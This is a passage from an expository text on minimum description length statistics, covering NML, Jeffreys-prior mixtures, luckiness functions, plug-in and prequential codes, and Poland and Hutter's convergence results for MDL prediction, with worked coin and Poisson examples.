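w(θ) = √J(θ) / ∫ √J(t) dt.

Substituting this density cancels √J(θ̂) and leaves exactly the NML expansion. The same calculation works for k parameters, with the determinant of J in place of J. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed this density, now called Jeffreys' prior, in 1946 for a different reason. It represents the same weighting whichever parameter describes the class, for example the odds of heads instead of the probability.

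For coins, Jeffreys' prior is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which gives the most weight to biases near 0 and 1, where a small difference in bias is easiest to detect. The Jeffreys mixture does not match NML at the edges themselves. If all tosses are heads, it uses about half a bit more, however many tosses there are. A difference of a few bits can also persist when the class is not an exponential family and does not contain the source.

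### The coin data

The table compares one-part and two-part codes for 100 tosses.

| Code | Total, 70 heads | Regret, 50 heads | Regret, 70 heads | Regret, 100 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-part, all 101 frequencies | 94.79 | 6.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 |
| Two-part, ten biases spaced by standard error | 91.71 | 5.11 | 3.58 | 4.21 |
| Mixture of the same ten biases | 91.64 | 4.11 | 3.51 | 4.20 |
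| Mixture, uniform weights | 91.26 | 3.01 | 3.13 | 6.66 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 91.78 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| NML | 91.85 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

On the sequence with 70 heads, NML needs more bits than every other code in the table except the first, but its regret never exceeds 3.72 bits for any sequence of this length. The uniform mixture does better on mixed sequences but much worse on a run of 100 heads. Its regret there is log₂(n + 1) bits, which grows twice as fast with n as NML's regret.

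The good codes, including careful two-part codes, differ little in length. Grünwald states that for smooth classes the best possible two-part code has the same expansion as NML, plus a bounded amount that disappears as the number of parameters grows. He adds that people often use much cruder two-part codes in practice. Wallace and Dowe report that for 1,000 tosses, the two-part code of the minimum message length school is on average 0.25 bits longer than the uniform mixture, and never more than 1.65 bits longer.

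### A two-part code without waste

A two-part code can even match the length of a one-part code exactly. The sender first states the number of heads, k, and then which of the sequences with k heads occurred. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, the first part takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. There are about 2.94 × 10^25 sequences with 70 heads, so the second part takes 84.60 bits. The total is 91.26 bits, the same as for the uniform mixture.

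This is no coincidence. The uniform mixture gives a sequence with k heads the probability

∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dθ = 1 / [(n + 1) (n choose k)],

and minus the logarithm of this is log₂(n + 1) + log₂(n choose k). One can also see it without calculus. Place n + 1 points at random on a line from 0 to 1. Let the first point be the bias of the coin, and count each other point as heads if it lies to the left of the first. The first point is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely. Given the number of heads, every order is equally likely too.

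This code has the same first part as the wasteful 94.79-bit code, which names the exact frequency, but its second part has codewords only for sequences with exactly 70 heads. Rissanen called this technique, in which the second part covers only the data that would have led the sender to that first part, complete coding.

NML instead removes the waste from the same two-part code by shortening every codeword by 2.93 bits. Complete coding saves 3.53 bits on the sequence with 70 heads but nothing on the one with 100 heads, because the coin with bias 1 wastes no probability on other sequences.

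Wallace and Dowe object that complete coding undermines the choice of a hypothesis. A finer grid can lengthen an ordinary two-part code, but with complete coding it never lengthens the total and usually shortens it, until each grid point covers only data with the same relevant statistics, which for coins means the same number of heads. The stated bias then no longer matters, because every coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1 gives all sequences with 70 heads equal probability. The second part therefore takes 84.60 bits whether the grid point is labelled 0.7 or 0.2. They conclude that such code lengths are valid for choosing between model classes but not for choosing a hypothesis within one.

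### When the sum is infinite

NML needs a finite C, and many common classes do not have one. Take normal distributions with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean μ. Data whose average lies between a and b contribute

(b − a)√n / (σ√(2π))

to C (an integral here, since the data are continuous). The contribution grows in proportion to the length of the interval, so C is infinite if the average can be any real number. There are infinitely many distinguishable means, and no code has a bounded regret for all of them. Jeffreys' prior fails as well, because a constant density on the whole line does not integrate to 1.

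One remedy is to allow only averages between −K and K. The regret is then log₂ K + ½ log₂(n/2π) − log₂ σ + 1. For 100 measurements with σ = 1, it is 6 bits if K = 8 and 13 bits if K = 1,024. Grünwald and Roos find this restriction unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundary. The sender could choose K after seeing the data and state it in a first part, which takes about 2 log₂ log₂ K bits, but the code would then be wasteful in the way two-part codes are. Rissanen proposed normalizing a second time to remove this waste. Grünwald notes that the result still depends on where the scale's zero point is.

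The more general repair is a luckiness function v(θ), a nonnegative function that multiplies the probabilities before the maximum:

P_v(x) = max over θ of [P_θ(x) v(θ)] / C_v,

where C_v is the sum or integral of the numerator over all possible data. A constant v gives ordinary NML. If v is a set of weights on a grid, the result is a two-part code with its waste normalized away. Shtarkov's argument still works, but the benchmark changes from the best fit to the smallest value of −log₂ P_θ(x) − log₂ v(θ). The code exceeds this benchmark by log₂ C_v bits on every data set, and no other code has a smaller worst case.

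The name reflects the fact that a user is lucky, and has small regret, if the data fit a hypothesis with a large v. For the normal mean, with σ = 1 and 100 measurements, let v(μ) = exp(−μ²/(2τ²)), a bell curve of width τ around zero. With τ = 1, the regret relative to the best-fitting mean is 3.3 bits if the measurements average 0 and 21.2 bits if they average 5. With τ = 10, the corresponding regrets are 6.6 and 6.8 bits. Someone who expects an average near zero can therefore save about 3.3 bits with the narrow curve, but needs 14.4 more bits if the average turns out to be 5.

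This looks a lot like choosing a prior, and here the code lengths are identical to those of a mixture whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Grünwald and Roos say that exact agreement is rare. But in large samples from regular classes, a luckiness function v gives nearly the same code lengths as a prior proportional to v(θ)√|J(θ)|, as long as this product has a finite integral.

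Grünwald and Roos nevertheless see an important difference between a luckiness function and a prior. A Bayesian who gives a simple hypothesis a high prior considers it likely to be true or at least a sound basis for predictions. Someone who favours it with a luckiness function may only hope that it will do for now, and may be almost certain that more data will favour a complex one. They also point out that v need not integrate to 1. But they accept that the user has to choose v and that the choice is often partly subjective. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but only relative to a benchmark that includes the user's preferences.

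Their preferred default reduces this freedom by letting the first few data points determine v. It sets aside the first m items and defines v(θ) as the probability that θ gives them. For the normal mean, a single measurement is enough to make C_v finite. The remaining data then have a finite code length, and the best-scoring parameter is the maximum likelihood value for the whole data set, but the code length depends on which items come first.

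### Estimates without a discrete code

A luckiness function also provides a way to select a hypothesis within a class. One picks the θ that minimizes

−log₂ P_θ(x) − log₂ v(θ),

ignoring C_v because it is the same for every θ. Statisticians call this a penalized estimator, with −log₂ v(θ) as the penalty. In the two-part method, the penalty is the length of an actual codeword, so the hypotheses must come from a countable list. Some proponents of MDL believed that this restriction to discrete codes led to inherently better estimates.

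Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that two-part estimators converge quickly to the true source if the codewords satisfy a condition slightly stricter than the Kraft inequality and hypotheses close to the source have short enough codewords. No equally general theorem covered penalties that don't correspond to codewords. In his 2007 textbook, Grünwald listed as an open problem whether weights on a countable set have a special status.

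Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, proved a bound on a version of the excess risk that applies to every estimator and every luckiness function. The excess risk is how much worse the chosen hypothesis does on new data, on average, than the best one in the class. The bound is the sum of the chosen hypothesis's excess loss on the observed data and a complexity term, divided by n. The complexity term generalizes log₂ C, and with different luckiness functions it becomes the complexity of NML, of a two-part code or of other codes. In their analysis every code corresponds to a luckiness function and every luckiness function to a code, so the link between short codes and small risk is not limited to one kind of code.

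Grünwald and Roos conclude that all the consistency and convergence results for two-part estimators also hold for general penalized ones, so neither the mathematics nor the code-length interpretation requires a countable list. The conditions are even weaker than Barron and Cover's. If the class contains the source, a modified complexity only has to grow more slowly than n, and the more slowly it grows, the faster the estimate converges. The results cover the Lasso, a popular regression method that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, even though its coefficients can be any real numbers.

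The result also answers part of Wallace and Dowe's objection. A one-part message does not state a parameter value, but the theorem justifies a penalized estimate directly, so the message does not need to include it. This justification is only partly based on code length, because the modified complexity raises the probabilities of the chosen hypothesis to a power η below 1. With η = 1, it would be the ordinary complexity of the luckiness code, whose slow growth does not guarantee convergence.

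Grünwald and Roos still recommend discrete codes when the choice is discrete, such as which of m variables to include in a regression. Their code first encodes how many variables to include and then which ones, just as the waste-free coin code encodes the number of heads and then the sequence. Encoding a choice of 3 variables out of 20 takes log₂ 21 + log₂ 1,140 ≈ 14.5 bits.

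## Write a code by predicting each item from the last

Under a mixture of coins, the probability of heads on the next toss depends on the tosses so far, so the mixture is also a forecasting rule. Its code length measures how good the forecasts are. By the definition of conditional probability, every distribution P over sequences satisfies the chain rule

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

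where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second item given the first. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log₂ P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

The left-hand side is the code length of the sequence. Each term on the right is the logarithmic loss of one forecast, which is small if the forecast gave a high probability to the item that occurred. The total loss equals the code length for every sequence, whatever the source of the data.

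### Every forecasting strategy defines a code

The equation also works in the other direction, so any rule that turns the items so far into probabilities for the next one gives a code for whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities that the rule gives to its items. For a fixed beginning, the products for all possible last items add up to the product for the beginning alone. Repeating this step back to the first item shows that the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to 1, so by the Kraft inequality a prefix code with matching lengths exists. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid independently built on this equivalence in 1984. Dawid called the approach "prequential", a combination of "predictive" and "sequential".

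The receiver can decode such a code without knowing any parameter values. After decoding each item, the receiver computes the same forecast for the next item as the sender did and uses it to decode that item.

Regret is then also the forecaster's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. The NML regret of 3.72 bits is the smallest extra loss that any forecaster can guarantee for 100 tosses.

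Grünwald and Roos use this equivalence to compare MDL with cross-validation, which fits a hypothesis to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each item from all the others, including later ones, whereas a prequential code uses only earlier items. A class therefore gets no credit for fitting an item the forecaster has already seen.

Logarithmic loss also determines how much money a gambler would make by betting on the forecasts. Suppose the gambler bets on each toss at even odds, dividing all the available money between heads and tails in proportion to their forecast probabilities. Each bit saved relative to the fair-coin code doubles the final sum. The Jeffreys mixture saves 8.22 bits on the sequence with 70 heads, so a gambler using it would end with about 300 times the initial stake.

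### The plug-in procedure

The simplest way to turn a class into a forecasting strategy is to keep using the hypothesis that looks best so far.

1. Choose an estimator, which is a rule for picking one hypothesis from the data so far, and smooth it so that no possible outcome ever gets probability zero.
2. Forecast the next item with the hypothesis that the estimator picks.
3. Observe the item and add its logarithmic loss to the total.
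4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

The total is the length of a plug-in code. Machine learning theorists call the strategy "follow the leader" when the estimator is maximum likelihood. A plug-in code doesn't require the integral used in a mixture code or the sum over all possible sequences used in NML. Updating after every item can still take a lot of computation, so people usually update neural networks after blocks of data.

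A common smoothed estimate of the probability of heads is (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1). The table applies it to the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads.

| Toss | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Outcome | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5/1 = 0.500 | heads | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5/2 = 0.750 | heads | 0.415 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5/3 ≈ 0.833 | tails | 2.585 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5/4 = 0.625 | heads | 0.678 |

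The four probabilities multiply to 5/128, so the total is 4.68 bits. The best coin in hindsight, with bias 0.75, gives 3.25 bits, so the regret is 1.43 bits.

Integrating θ³(1 − θ) over θ, weighted by Jeffreys' prior, also gives 5/128. A mixture's forecast for heads is the average bias, weighted by the prior and by how well each bias fits the tosses so far. With Jeffreys' prior, that average is exactly (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1), so the plug-in code and the Jeffreys mixture have the same length on every sequence of tosses. A uniform prior gives Laplace's older rule, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2).

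The match depends on an average of several coins being, for a single toss, another coin. Grünwald and Roos note that exact agreement is special to coins and to their generalization to more than two outcomes, such as dice. Poisson distributions, for example, describe counts of independent events, such as calls per hour, and have a variance equal to their mean. An average of different Poisson distributions has a larger variance than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. After ten counts, the Jeffreys mixture's forecast has a variance 10% larger than its mean, while a plug-in forecast has a variance equal to its mean.

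### Starting up

Without smoothing, the procedure fails almost immediately. Before the first toss there is no maximum likelihood estimate. After two heads the estimated probability of heads is 1, so a tail on the third toss would take infinitely many bits to encode, and the total code length would stay infinite whatever came next.

*Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* (Grünwald and de Rooij, 2005) describes two remedies. One is to add invented data before the first item. The estimate (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1) does this with a single invented toss that counts as half a head. The other is to encode tosses at one bit each until both heads and tails have appeared, and then use the observed frequency.

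The late start takes 3.6 bits for heads, heads, tails, heads, about one bit fewer than the smoothed estimate. But if all 100 tosses are heads, the late-start code never gets past its first stage and uses 100 bits, compared with 4.15 for the smoothed estimate. For classes of counts, the plain estimate causes trouble while every count so far is zero. When de Rooij compared two such classes experimentally in *Minimum Description Length Model Selection* (2008), he used the same code for the initial zeros under both, so that they could not affect the comparison.

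### The order of the data

The plug-in code for coins gives every order of the same tosses the same length. So does any mixture of hypotheses that treat the items as independent. For most other classes, the length of a plug-in code depends on the order of the data. Suppose a forecaster of Poisson counts starts with one invented count of 4. If the data are 2 and then 6, the forecasts have means 4 and 3 and the total is 7.08 bits. If the data are 6 and then 2, the means are 4 and 5 and the total is 6.83 bits.

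The plug-in code needs ordered data, which is reasonable for a time series but awkward for a set of measurements with no natural order. Rissanen suggested using whichever order gives the shortest code. He treated the plug-in code length as an approximation to stochastic complexity rather than another definition of it, and gave the need for ordered data and the start-up problem as his reasons.

### Knowing when the data will end

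A plug-in code, like a mixture with fixed weights, can continue for as long as data arrive. An NML code can't, because its forecasts depend on the total number of items planned. After one head, for example, the NML probability of a second head is 0.8 if two tosses are planned. As the planned length grows, this probability approaches 0.75, which is the Jeffreys forecast at any length.

Hedayati and Bartlett, in *The Optimality of Jeffreys Prior for Online Density Estimation*, prove that in regular parametric classes a mixture can predict optimally only if it uses Jeffreys' prior. For coins, even this mixture does not quite match NML when all tosses are heads. Grünwald and Roos report a proof by Kazuho Watanabe and Roos that no strategy that ignores the planned length can close such a gap, even for very long sequences. Adjusting the prior slightly to suit the planned length does close it. For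 100 tosses, the adjusted estimate of the probability of heads is about (heads + 0.425)/(tosses + 0.85), and the code length for 100 heads falls from 4.15 to 3.73 bits, close to NML's 3.72.

### When the source is outside the class

For many classes with k parameters, a plug-in code with a suitably smoothed estimate has an expected regret of (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant if the source belongs to the class, as do mixture and NML codes. The plug-in code is often much easier to compute, but Grünwald and de Rooij showed that its regret no longer matches theirs under misspecification, when the source is outside the class.

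Their theorem concerns one-parameter exponential families, such as Poisson distributions, and independent data from an almost arbitrary source. They compare the code with the hypothesis in the class that has the smallest expected code length, which for Poisson distributions is the one with the same mean as the source. The plug-in code's expected excess over this hypothesis is

½ × (variance of the data / variance of that hypothesis) × ln n,

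plus a constant. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For mixture, NML and good two-part codes, the excess is ½ ln n plus a constant, with no variance ratio.

The ratio comes from the error in the estimated mean. Let v be the variance of the data and u the variance of the best hypothesis. After i items, the squared error of the observed mean is v/i on average. Predicting with this slightly wrong mean adds about the squared error divided by 2u to the loss on the next item, or v/(2ui) nats on average. The sum of 1/i over n items is about ln n, so the total extra loss is about ½(v/u) ln n.

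Suppose visitors to a museum always arrive in pairs, and the number of pairs per minute follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The number of visitors per minute then has mean 4 and variance 8, twice the variance of a Poisson distribution with mean 4. After 100 minutes, the expected extra loss on the next count is 0.01 nats, instead of the 0.005 it would be if the counts were Poisson. Over 1,000 minutes, the plug-in code loses about ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, or 10.0 bits, apart from the constant, while a mixture loses 5.0 bits. The difference between the two codes grows by half a bit each time the number of counts doubles.

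If the data vary less than the best hypothesis implies, the plug-in code is shorter than the mixture code. In an extreme example from Grünwald and de Rooij, every count is 4. The estimated mean is then exactly right from the second item on, so the plug-in code's excess stays constant while the mixture code's keeps growing. This example also shows that Rissanen's reordering cannot make the two codes agree, because reordering identical counts changes nothing.

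The problem does not arise for coins, because any source of independent tosses with a fixed probability of heads is itself a coin, so the ratio is always 1. In nearly all other one-parameter exponential families, a cleverer estimator does not help. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, prove that for suitable sources with a larger variance, every estimator that picks a hypothesis from the class has at least the excess given by the formula, except at a negligible set of means. This is because no estimator can converge to the mean of such a source fast enough.

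### The effect on model comparison

If two classes do not overlap, at least one of them is misspecified. De Rooij compared Poisson distributions with geometric ones, which can describe the number of failures before the first success. A geometric distribution with mean μ has variance μ(μ + 1), so at mean 4 its variance is 20, while the Poisson distribution's is 4. The table shows only the logarithmic part of the excess for 100 counts with mean 4.

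| Source of the counts | Class | Variance ratio | Plug-in code | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson | Poisson | 1 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Poisson | Geometric | 0.2 | 0.7 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Geometric | Poisson | 5 | 16.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Geometric | Geometric | 1 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

Plug-in codes thus favour the geometric class whichever source generated the data. This helps if the data are geometric, but it gives the geometric class an undeserved advantage of 2.7 bits if they are Poisson. That advantage grows only with log n, while each Poisson count favours the correct class by about 0.6 bits on average, so the advantage stops affecting the choice of class in large samples but can change it in small ones.

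De Rooij tested this with simulated data. He drew sequences of eight counts with mean 8, half from each source, and converted the differences in code length into probabilities. About 60% of the sequences that the plug-in codes classified as geometric with 80% confidence were Poisson. In another test, with mean 4, nine out of ten sequences were geometric, which should have suited the plug-in codes. After 25 counts, they still had a higher error rate than a reference method that knew the true mean, because they misclassified so many Poisson sequences. Mixtures with Jeffreys' prior were reliable in all his tests. He started them from the first count because the prior has no finite integral.

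He had chosen these two classes because the NML sum is infinite for both, and that is when a plug-in code is most tempting. Comparing a small class with a large one raises a separate problem, which is that the large class learns slowly at first. A later code called the switch distribution addresses this.

### Repairing the forecasts

A plug-in forecast treats the estimated mean as certain, so it is slightly too narrow. For normal distributions with a known variance σ², a mixture with a normal prior forecasts with a normal distribution centred on a smoothed mean, but its variance is roughly σ²(1 + 1/n) after n items. This small widening is enough to remove the variance ratio.

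Grünwald and Kotłowski found a similar correction for other classes. If the estimated hypothesis has mean m and variance u, they multiply the probability it gives to the next item x by

[1 + (x − m)²/(2nu)] / [1 + 1/(2n)].

The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the average of (x − m)² under the estimated hypothesis is u. After 100 Poisson counts with mean 4, the correction lowers the probability of a 4 by 0.5% and raises the probability of a 10 by 4%. The corrected forecast is no longer a Poisson distribution, but computing it requires no integral.

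If r is the variance ratio, the uncorrected forecast loses r/(2n) nats on average. Dividing by 1 + 1/(2n) adds another 1/(2n) to the loss, while the numerator reduces it by about r/(2n), because data with a larger variance fall far from the mean more often. This leaves a loss of 1/(2n) whatever r is, and summing over the items gives ½ ln n.

In *Following the Flattened Leader*, Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij extended the correction to k parameters and proved that its regret is (k/2) ln n plus a constant on every individual sequence, if the data are bounded and the estimates stay away from the edge of the class. They also repeated the Poisson and geometric experiments and found that the correction removed most of the bias on Poisson data, but on geometric data the bias towards the geometric class still grew with the sample size. The mixture remained somewhat more reliable, but it can require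 too much computation for other classes.

Another repair includes the item being predicted in the estimate. For each possible next item, the forecaster finds the hypothesis that best fits the past data together with that item, and takes the probability that hypothesis gives the whole extended sequence. It then divides these probabilities by their sum to get the forecast. After one head, the probabilities are 1 for another head and ¼ for a tail, so the forecast for heads is 0.8. This is the NML forecast for a sequence of two tosses. The method, called sequential NML, always treats the next item as the last one, so it doesn't need to know the planned length. *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation* (2011) proves that the regret of sequential NML is at most (k/2) ln n plus a constant for general exponential families. The proof doesn't need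 to assume that the data are bounded, as it would for plain maximum likelihood forecasts.

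## Predict with one selected hypothesis or with the mixture

To forecast with a two-part code, one selects the hypothesis that gives the data so far the shortest two-part description and uses it to predict the next item. This is a plug-in strategy whose estimator picks from a countable list. One can instead predict with the mixture of the same hypotheses, with the same weights.

Suppose the list contains the true source S, with code length L(S) and weight w = 2^(−L(S)). The two-part code and the mixture code then have the same bound. On every data sequence, each is at most L(S) = log₂(1/w) bits longer than the code based on S. By the chain rule, the mixture's code length equals the total loss of its forecasts. The two-part code length need not equal the total loss of the selected hypotheses' forecasts, because the code selects a hypothesis using the whole sequence, while a forecaster has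 to select one before each item arrives.

An example with two coins shows the difference. Suppose the list contains a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, each with a 1-bit codeword, and the fair coin generates the tosses. After one tail, the total code length is 1 bit with the always-tails coin and 2 bits with the fair coin, so the forecaster selects always-tails. If the second toss is heads, the two-part code for both tosses uses the fair coin and takes 3 bits, one more than the fair coin's own code. But the forecaster has already given heads a probability of zero, so its logarithmic loss is infinite.

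For this reason, Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, measure the squared error of the forecasts instead. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible next items, of the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The total expected squared error is the sum of these errors over all steps, averaged over data from S. If this total is a finite number C, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and the expected number of steps at which a forecast is off by more than ε is at most C/ε².

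### Static and dynamic forecasts

Let R(x) be the largest weighted probability that any hypothesis on the list gives to the data x:

R(x) = max over listed H of w(H) P_H(x).

The two-part code length is −log₂ R(x). Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, distinguish two main ways to forecast with it. Static MDL selects the hypothesis that attains the maximum for the data so far and uses its probabilities for the next item. Dynamic MDL looks for the best description of the data together with each possible next item a, and forecasts

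R(xa) / R(x),

where xa is x followed by a. Different next items may therefore call for different hypotheses.

In the two-coin example, the dynamic forecasts after one tail are 1 for tails and 1/4 for heads. They add up to 1.25, so the forecaster divides both by 1.25, which gives heads a probability of 0.2. The static forecast for heads is 0, and the mixture's is 1/6. Like sequential NML, dynamic MDL includes the predicted item in the estimate, so its forecasts need normalizing.

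### The bound for the mixture

The total expected squared error of the mixture is at most ln(1/w). Solomonoff proved this in 1978 for the class of computable sources, and the proof works for any countable list. The mixture's probability for x is a sum that includes the term w S(x), so on every sequence

ln S(x) − ln P_mix(x) ≤ ln(1/w).

By the chain rule, the expected value of the left-hand side is the sum over all steps of the expected relative entropy between the true probabilities and the forecast. The squared error between any two distributions is at most their relative entropy in nats, so the expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence.

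### The bound for the selected hypothesis

For normalized dynamic MDL, Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 1/w + ln(1/w). Let s(x) be the sum that the forecaster divides by after seeing x:

s(x) = Σ R(xa) / R(x), summing over the possible next items a.

If every hypothesis is a proper distribution, this sum is at least 1, because the hypothesis selected for x alone contributes 1. Dividing by s(x) adds ln s(x) to the forecast's logarithmic loss. The expected total loss, compared with that of the true source, therefore has two parts.

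The first part is the loss before normalizing. The ratios R(xa)/R(x) multiply to R of the whole sequence divided by R of the empty sequence. R(x) is also at least w S(x), so this part is at most ln(1/w), the same bound as for the mixture.

The second part is the expected sum of the terms ln s(x). Since ln s ≤ s − 1, its contribution at each step is at most

Σ [S(x) / R(x)] × [Σ R(xa) − R(x)],

where the outer sum runs over all possible sequences x up to that step and the inner sum over a. Here the extra factor enters. The ratio S(x)/R(x) can be as large as 1/w, and it multiplies the rest of the expression instead of standing inside a logarithm. After replacing the ratio by 1/w, one can add up the remaining brackets over all steps. Successive terms cancel and leave the sum of R over all complete sequences minus R of the empty sequence. This is at most 1, because R never exceeds the mixture.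 The second part is therefore at most 1/w.

Static MDL has a bound of the same order. Before normalizing, the dynamic forecast for each item is at least as high as the static one. The differences add up to s(x) − 1, whose expected total is at most 1/w, as already shown. Poland and Hutter (2005) use this argument to obtain a bound of 21/w. They also show that someone who bases decisions on any of these forecasts, with a known and bounded loss for each decision, loses no more per step in the long run than someone who knows the source.

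The mixture's bound is about 0.69 L(S), where L(S) is the length of the source's codeword in bits, while the bound for a selected hypothesis is proportional to 2^L(S). For a 20-bit codeword, the bounds are 13.9 for the mixture and about a million for normalized dynamic MDL.

### A list of 1,024 sequences

Poland and Hutter give an example in which the larger bound is accurate up to a constant factor. Each of N hypotheses has weight 1/N and predicts a single infinite sequence with certainty. The first predicts only 0s, the second a 1 followed by only 0s, the third two 1s followed by only 0s, and so on. The last, which is the true source, predicts only 1s.

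Take N = 1,024, so that naming a hypothesis takes 10 bits. At step t, the data so far are t − 1 ones, which rule out the first t − 1 hypotheses and leave 1,025 − t. Exactly one of these predicts that the next digit is 0. The mixture therefore gives 0 a probability of 1/(1,025 − t), which starts at about 0.001 and reaches ½ only at step 1,023. Its total squared error is

2 × (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/1,024²) ≈ 1.29,

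well below the bound of ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9.

Dynamic MDL compares only the best hypothesis that predicts 0 with the best one that predicts 1. The two have equal weights, so the normalized forecast is ½ for each digit at each of the first 1,023 steps, even though up to 1,023 hypotheses predict a 1 and only one predicts a 0. The squared error is ½ per step, for a total of (N − 1)/2 = 511.5. The sum s(x) is 2 at each of these steps, so the terms s(x) − 1 add up to 1,023, just below the proof's upper bound of 1/w = 1,024.

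The code lengths do not reflect this difference. After 1,023 ones, the two-part code and the mixture code have both used 10 bits. A prequential code based on the normalized dynamic forecasts would have used 1,023 bits.

For static MDL, the result depends entirely on how the forecaster breaks ties, because all remaining hypotheses have the same total description length.

| Forecaster | Probability of 0 at step t | Total squared error |
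| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture | 1/(1,025 − t) | 1.29 |
| Normalized dynamic MDL | ½ | 511.5 |
| Static MDL, ties go to the true source | 0 | 0 |
| Static MDL, ties broken at random | 0 or 1 | 13.0 on average |
| Static MDL, ties go to the next hypothesis to fail | 1 | 2,046 |

The underlying problem remains without ties. Giving the true source very slightly less weight than the others, and each of the others slightly less than the one before it, removes every tie and gives static MDL the worst result in the table. Doubling the true source's weight eliminates static MDL's errors, but dynamic MDL still accumulates an error of 227.

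*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) describes the general pattern for hypotheses that each predict one sequence. Static MDL predicts with the simplest hypothesis still consistent with the data, and a wrong prediction is guaranteed to eliminate only that hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is the mth simplest, static MDL can make m − 1 errors. A forecaster who follows the weighted majority errs only when hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight are wrong, and each error eliminates all of them. If the mth hypothesis has a code length of about 2 log₂ m bits, this forecaster makes at most about 2 log₂ m errors. For m = 1,024, the limit is about 20 errors, compared with 1,023 for static MDL.

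### Coins and smooth classes

Poland and Hutter (2006) prove in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that the gap can also occur with less artificial hypotheses, when every hypothesis is a coin. Their list gives equal weights to a fair coin, which is the source, and coins with biases 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. With 1,024 coins, the total squared error is at least 24 for static MDL and at most 6.9 for the mixture. With 2^20 coins, it is at least 24,900 for static MDL and at most 13.9 for the mixture.

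The k-th biased coin differs from the fair one by about 2^(−k). For roughly the first 4^k tosses, chance can easily move the observed frequency by that much, so this coin has an appreciable probability of being selected. Each forecast made with it has a squared error of about 4^(−k), so over 4^k tosses every coin on the list contributes about the same constant amount to the total error. The mixture avoids most of this error because it spreads its weight over all the coins that fit about equally well, and most of them are much closer to 0.5.

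However, these errors are far less harmful than those in the example with 1,024 sequences, where the dynamic forecast stays at ½ for 1,023 steps. With the coins, the expected squared error after n tosses is at most of order L(S)/n, and the total is large only because the errors continue for so long. After a trillion tosses, only about the first 20 of the 1,023 biased coins have contributed to the total error. Poland and Hutter consider this behaviour tolerable in practice and suggest that the total error may not be the right measure of how fast a method converges.

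The example also relies on an odd code that gives 10-bit codewords to the last biases on the list, which differ from 0.5 only after a thousand binary digits. If the list contains all biases with finitely many binary digits, and each codeword has at least as many bits as its bias has binary digits, the total error of static MDL is at most proportional to L(S), as it is for the mixture. A similar bound holds whenever biases very close to the true one have long codewords. For any finite list of coins, the total error is at most proportional to the number of coins plus L(S), so it stays small in a test between two or three biases with any reasonable weights.

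In smooth parametric classes, where the parameters can take any value in a range, the total squared error is usually infinite for both selection and the mixture. The error at step n is of order 1/n, so the total grows like ln n. Both methods achieve this rate under suitable conditions, such as independent data and a sensible prior. The exponential gap is therefore a concern with unusual lists of hypotheses and unusual weights, and above all with data whose items depend on one another or follow changing rules. For independent data, there are also general bounds on the error at each step, some of which need a slightly heavier penalty on the hypothesis's length.

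### Predicting the whole future

Even when selection learns slowly, it eventually predicts both the next item and the more distant future as well as the true source does. Hutter proves this for any countable list of hypotheses that contains the source. With probability 1, the total variation distance between the selected hypothesis and the source goes to zero as the data grow. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event in the infinite future.

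This is a much stronger requirement than accurate forecasts of the next item. Coins with biases 0.500 and 0.501 give almost the same forecast for one toss, but their total variation distance over infinite sequences is 1, because their long-run frequencies of heads almost certainly differ. The theorem also does not assume independence, stationarity or any other regularity. It therefore covers series like the weather, where one event, such as a volcanic eruption, may change everything that follows.

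The proof compares each hypothesis Q with the source S through the ratio Q(x)/S(x), which converges with probability 1 as the data grow. If the limit is zero, the two-part method eventually ranks S above Q. If the limit is positive, the forecasts of Q approach those of S in total variation. Hutter derives this second step from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which also gives the corresponding result for the mixture. Therefore, if the list of hypotheses is finite, every hypothesis that the method keeps selecting eventually predicts like the source.

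An infinite list needs one more step, because new hypotheses might keep being selected. Poland and Hutter (2005) show that the probability of Q ever having a shorter total description than S is at most w(Q)/w. Since the weights have a finite sum, the hypotheses far down the list have a negligible combined chance of ever being selected.

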